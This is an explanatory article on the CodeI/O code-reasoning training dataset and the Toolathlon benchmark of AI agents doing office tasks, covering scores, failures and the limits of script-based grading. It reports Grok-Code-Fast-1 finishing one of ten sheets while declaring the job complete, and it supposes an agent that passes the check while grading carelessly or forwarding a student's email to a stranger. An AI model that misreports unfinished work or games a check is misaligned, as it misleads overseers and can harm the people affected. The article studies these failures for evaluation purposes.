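CodeI/O started from about 810,000 code files. DeepSeek-V2.5, an open model, rewrote each file as a function that could run on its own. It also wrote a short problem statement and a second program to generate suitable inputs. The team ran the functions and recorded the outputs. They dropped code that failed, ran too long or involved randomness, and the remaining 455,000 or so files supplied the 3.5 million exercises. Roughly half the exercises involve predicting the output from a given input, and the rest involve finding an input that would produce a given output.

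One function in the paper finds the smallest number of coins that add up to an amount. At each step it either uses the first coin in the list or drops that coin from the list, and it keeps whichever choice needs fewer coins:

fewest(amount, coins) = min(1 + fewest(amount − first coin, coins), fewest(amount, remaining coins))

In the forward exercise, the amount is 25 and the coins are 1, 4 and 7. DeepSeek-V2.5 reasons in ordinary English that three 7s and one 4 make 25, which takes four coins. It then tries two 7s, one 7 and no 7s, and calculates that each option takes seven coins. Its answer of 4 matches the recorded output.

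In the backward exercise, the model is given the output 4 and must find an amount and a set of coins that produce it. Many answers are correct, so a program runs the function on the proposed input instead of comparing that input with a stored one. DeepSeek-V2.5 tries three combinations that need too few coins, then proposes 13 with coins of 1, 2 and 5. Making 13 takes at least four coins (5 + 5 + 2 + 1), so the function returns 4 and the answer passes.

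One step on the way to that answer is wrong. DeepSeek-V2.5 gives three as the number of coins needed to make 6 from coins of 1, 3 and 4, but two 3s are enough. The check covers only the final answer, so it can't catch the mistake. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly criticises a later system for rewarding only the outcome during training. Another system, ExecVerify, also tests whether the model can predict which line runs next and what value a variable holds. Even then, the model can be rewarded for steps that contradict each other.

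DeepSeek-V2.5 got about half of its first answers right. To build an improved dataset, CodeI/O++, the team told the model which answers had failed and asked it to try again. When it had proposed a wrong input, they also showed it the output that input produced. The model corrected about 10% of the failures, and the training examples include both attempts and the feedback. Another round of revision fixed far fewer, since the model often repeated the same faulty reasoning.

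### How much the exercises helped

Li and colleagues trained four models on the exercises and then on general fine-tuning data. They compared these models with copies that had only the general fine-tuning, and with copies that had trained on other datasets before the general fine-tuning. The table gives average scores, out of 100, on 14 benchmarks in code, mathematics, science, logic and common sense.

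| Base model | General fine-tuning only | Best other dataset | CodeI/O | CodeI/O++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 57.2 | 57.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 49.3 | 50.6 | 51.2 | 52.1 |
| DeepSeek Coder v2 Lite 16B | 51.6 | 52.1 | 53.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 59.5 | 60.4 | 60.9 | 61.5 |

The gains are consistent but small, and some of them come from practice on the tested tasks. On three of the 14 benchmarks, the model must give the inputs or outputs of code, which is what it practises in the exercises. Those three account for about a third of Qwen's gain from CodeI/O and nearly two-thirds of LLaMA's. On the other 11, Qwen gained about 2.1 points on average and each of the other models a little under one. The exercises improved reasoning outside code, but by less than the average gain across all 14 benchmarks.

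Further tests on Qwen help explain the improvement. Training on 7.7 million files of raw code left its average score at 54.8, the same as with no extra training stage. Training it to write the function from the problem statement gave 54.9. The benefit therefore seems to come from reasoning about what code does rather than from simply reading or writing it. The team also had DeepSeek-V2.5 rewrite the answers in WebInstruct, a general dataset of questions from the web. Models trained on the new version improved but still scored below those trained on CodeI/O, so learning from a strong model's answers doesn't explain the whole gain.

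Surprisingly, using a program to remove wrong answers from the data did not help Qwen, which scored 56.5 with the filtered data and 56.7 with a random half of the data that still included wrong answers. Li and colleagues suggest that filtering made the data less varied, presumably because the model fails most often on harder problems. The program's checks were therefore more useful for prompting revisions than for filtering, though even revision did not help the DeepSeek model.

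The team also looked for test questions that shared 13 consecutive words with the training data. They found such overlaps in 21.5% of the questions from LeetCode, a site for programming problems, mostly because related problems share a description. Qwen gained 3.8 points on that test with the overlapping questions and 3.9 without them, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain the gain.

Later research supports the idea that the structure of code matters for reasoning. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (ICLR 2026) describes 3,331 experiments with deliberately damaged code. Damage to the code's structure hurt the trained models more than damage to its meaning, especially in mathematics and programming. However, a newer method soon surpassed CodeI/O at teaching models to predict inputs and outputs. *CodeReasoner* (2025) presents a 7-billion-parameter model that beat a CodeI/O model and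 another small model by 27.1% to 40.2%. Its developers designed it for this narrower task and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from a reward.

Two of Li's other papers from this period are also about improving training data. *Diving into Self-Evolving Training for Multimodal Reasoning*, the paper with Wei Liu, studies models that learn from their own answers to questions about images. Their improvement levels off as training goes on, partly because the answers become less varied. The team reduced this problem by automatically adjusting how much randomness the model uses when writing answers. In *Programming Every Example*, small language models write short programs that clean each document before pre-training, for instance by deleting web menus. Models trained on the cleaned text scored more than 2% higher across a range of tests than those trained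 on the original.

### A test made of office work

Toolathlon uses programs to check a model's work on much longer tasks. Its 108 tasks involve 604 tools for operating 32 applications, including Google Calendar, the notes service Notion and the database Snowflake. Each tool performs a single action, such as reading a file or sending an email. The model uses most of the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to software.

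In 72 of the tasks, the agent starts with existing files or data, as people usually do in real work. Setting this up in Gmail would have been difficult, because a realistic inbox would need hundreds of registered accounts and a full reset before every test. Li and colleagues instead ran open-source programs on their own machines, such as Poste.io for email and Canvas for university courses.

The instructions are deliberately vague. In one task, the agent must update a table of job candidates from their CVs and handle anyone who applied for a closed position differently. It has to work out the format from existing entries and find out for itself which positions are closed. The team rejected tasks with more than one reasonable reading, so the missing details are always somewhere in the files or applications.

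Homework grading is the project's demonstration task. The agent must find the students' programs in an email inbox, run them and enter the grades in Canvas. A correct program earns 10 points and any other earns 0. The prompt names a file with the requirements and another with the students' ID numbers, and limits grading to each student's latest submission.

Suppose a student first sends a program that crashes and later sends one that works. The agent has to notice both emails, download the later attachment, read the requirements, run the program, match the student's name to an ID and enter a 10. When the agent stops, a script compares the final state of the software, in this case the grades in Canvas, with the correct state. An agent that graded the first email would leave a 0 there and fail the task, however well it described its work.

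### Where the agents failed in 2025

In October 2025, Claude-4.5-Sonnet did best of 17 model configurations, completing an average of 38.6% of the tasks over three attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was the best open model at 20.1%. Claude-4.5-Sonnet succeeded at least once on 51.9% of the tasks but all three times on only 20.4%, so a single success was weak evidence that it would complete the same task again.

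Many failures came from stopping too soon. One task asked for a sheet of pop-music statistics for each year of the 1940s. Grok-Code-Fast-1 completed only the 1940 sheet and stopped after 66 turns, with a message that the job was complete and that the same steps would work for the other years. On a task to track the work of more than ten software developers, Claude-4-Sonnet produced a table with 91 rows, while the correct table had 116.

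Models also missed indirect ways to reach a goal. DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly identified a dataset's licence but didn't update the web page, because the tool it had been using was read-only. The model had an access key and could have written a few lines of code to make the change.

Long tool outputs, such as the full source of a web page, lowered the success rate of most models. Tasks that took more turns were not always harder. Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5 both did better on the third of tasks that took the most turns than on the middle third. More reasoning did not help GPT-5, which scored 30.6% at its normal setting and 29.0% at a higher one. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents gained more from exploring than from reasoning longer.

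### Scores in 2026

Agents have improved greatly since then. In March 2026, Li and colleagues listed GPT-5.4 first on the benchmark's leaderboard, with 54.6%. By June, the best open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, had reached 51.8%, according to LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results.

That month the team published Toolathlon-Verified, the final version of the test, after people reviewed every prompt, correct answer and checking script. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 completed 80.6% of this version. The scores below come from different versions of the test and different agent software (the program that passes information between the model and its tools).

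| Date | Model | Version | Agent software | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude-4.5-Sonnet | Original | Li's team | 38.6 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Original | Li's team | 54.6 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Original | Claude Agent SDK | 47.2 |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Verified | Li's team | 76.2 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Verified | Anthropic | 79.9 |
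| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Verified | Anthropic | 80.6 |

The two results for Claude Opus 4.8 differ by 3.7 points, which shows how much the software can matter. The software from Li's team produced no record of any work in 11 of 324 attempts, and the leaderboard counted those attempts as failures. Anthropic found that the two sets of results agreed to within normal variation when it excluded those attempts. The 3.7-point gap is larger than the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so comparing Opus 5's score with the leaderboard's figure for Opus 4.8 would greatly overstate the improvement.

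In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) similarly complains that developers of coding agents often publish scores with few details about the software or prompts used to get them. OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models by the time that article appeared in September, so 80.6% may no longer be the highest score.

Differences in software are far too small to explain a rise from 38.6% to 80.6%. The corrected tasks may have contributed more, but nobody has reported a score for Claude-4.5-Sonnet on them. Reliability has also improved. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all three attempts on 73.1% of the tasks, compared with 20.4% for Claude-4.5-Sonnet on the original version.

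### Programs and models as judges

Li and colleagues defend their preference for fixed rules by citing established agent benchmarks that use them, rather than by grading the same attempts with both a script and a model. Still, their examples make a good case. Grok-Code-Fast-1 ended its work on the 1940s with a confident summary, which might have persuaded a judge that relied on the agent's account. In another task, Claude-4-Sonnet chose the right model to publish after 47 tool calls but did not upload the images that its description page needed. A reader could easily miss this in such a long record, but a script can check for the files.

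A script also always gives the same verdict for the same result, and it is not biased toward long or well-written answers. But the result may depend on live information. Some Toolathlon scripts look up current train times or Nvidia's shareholders, and Anthropic had to freeze the financial data to keep its runs comparable.

A script can also be consistently wrong, rejecting correct work every time, and people may then blame the models. Anthropic found a few remaining faults in Toolathlon-Verified, including one where the script rejects a correct answer because it refers to a code repository by its old name. It left them alone because they affect every model equally, which keeps the ranking fair but makes all the scores slightly too low. In Terminal-Bench (2026), a test of agents that work through a command line, one task asked for a query in PostgreSQL, a database system, but its script was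 written for another system's dialect. The developers revised 28 tasks, and agents then solved several that none had solved before.

Good scripts also take a lot of work. Each Toolathlon task took a graduate student four to six hours to build, and each round of checking took about five more hours. The authors, all computer science researchers or senior students, found or wrote the tasks themselves, which may be why many involve code repositories, datasets and servers.

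Toolathlon gives no credit for partly finished work, so an agent that fills in 115 of 116 rows scores the same as one that does nothing. This is a design choice, since the same method can give partial credit. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* also uses fixed rules and hidden correct answers, but reports a partial-credit score alongside the share of tasks that agents fully complete.

A more serious limit is that the task must have an end state that a program can recognise. One of Snorkel AI's tasks is to calculate legal fees from a billing register, and a script can compare the total with the right one. Legal Agent Benchmark, from the law software company Harvey, requires documents that a junior lawyer might write for a partner. No script could determine whether such a document is sound, so a language model marks it against criteria from experts. Anthropic used both this benchmark and Toolathlon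 to test Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 met 93.7% of the legal criteria on average but met all of them in only 23.6% of the tasks.

A correct end state can also hide poor or harmful work. In the homework task, an agent could ignore the requirements and give a 10 to every program that runs, and it would pass if every test program that ran also met the requirements. It could also forward a student's email to a stranger while entering the right grades. Anthropic describes Toolathlon's scripts as checking side effects as well as finished files, but a script can catch only the side effects its writer thought to check for.
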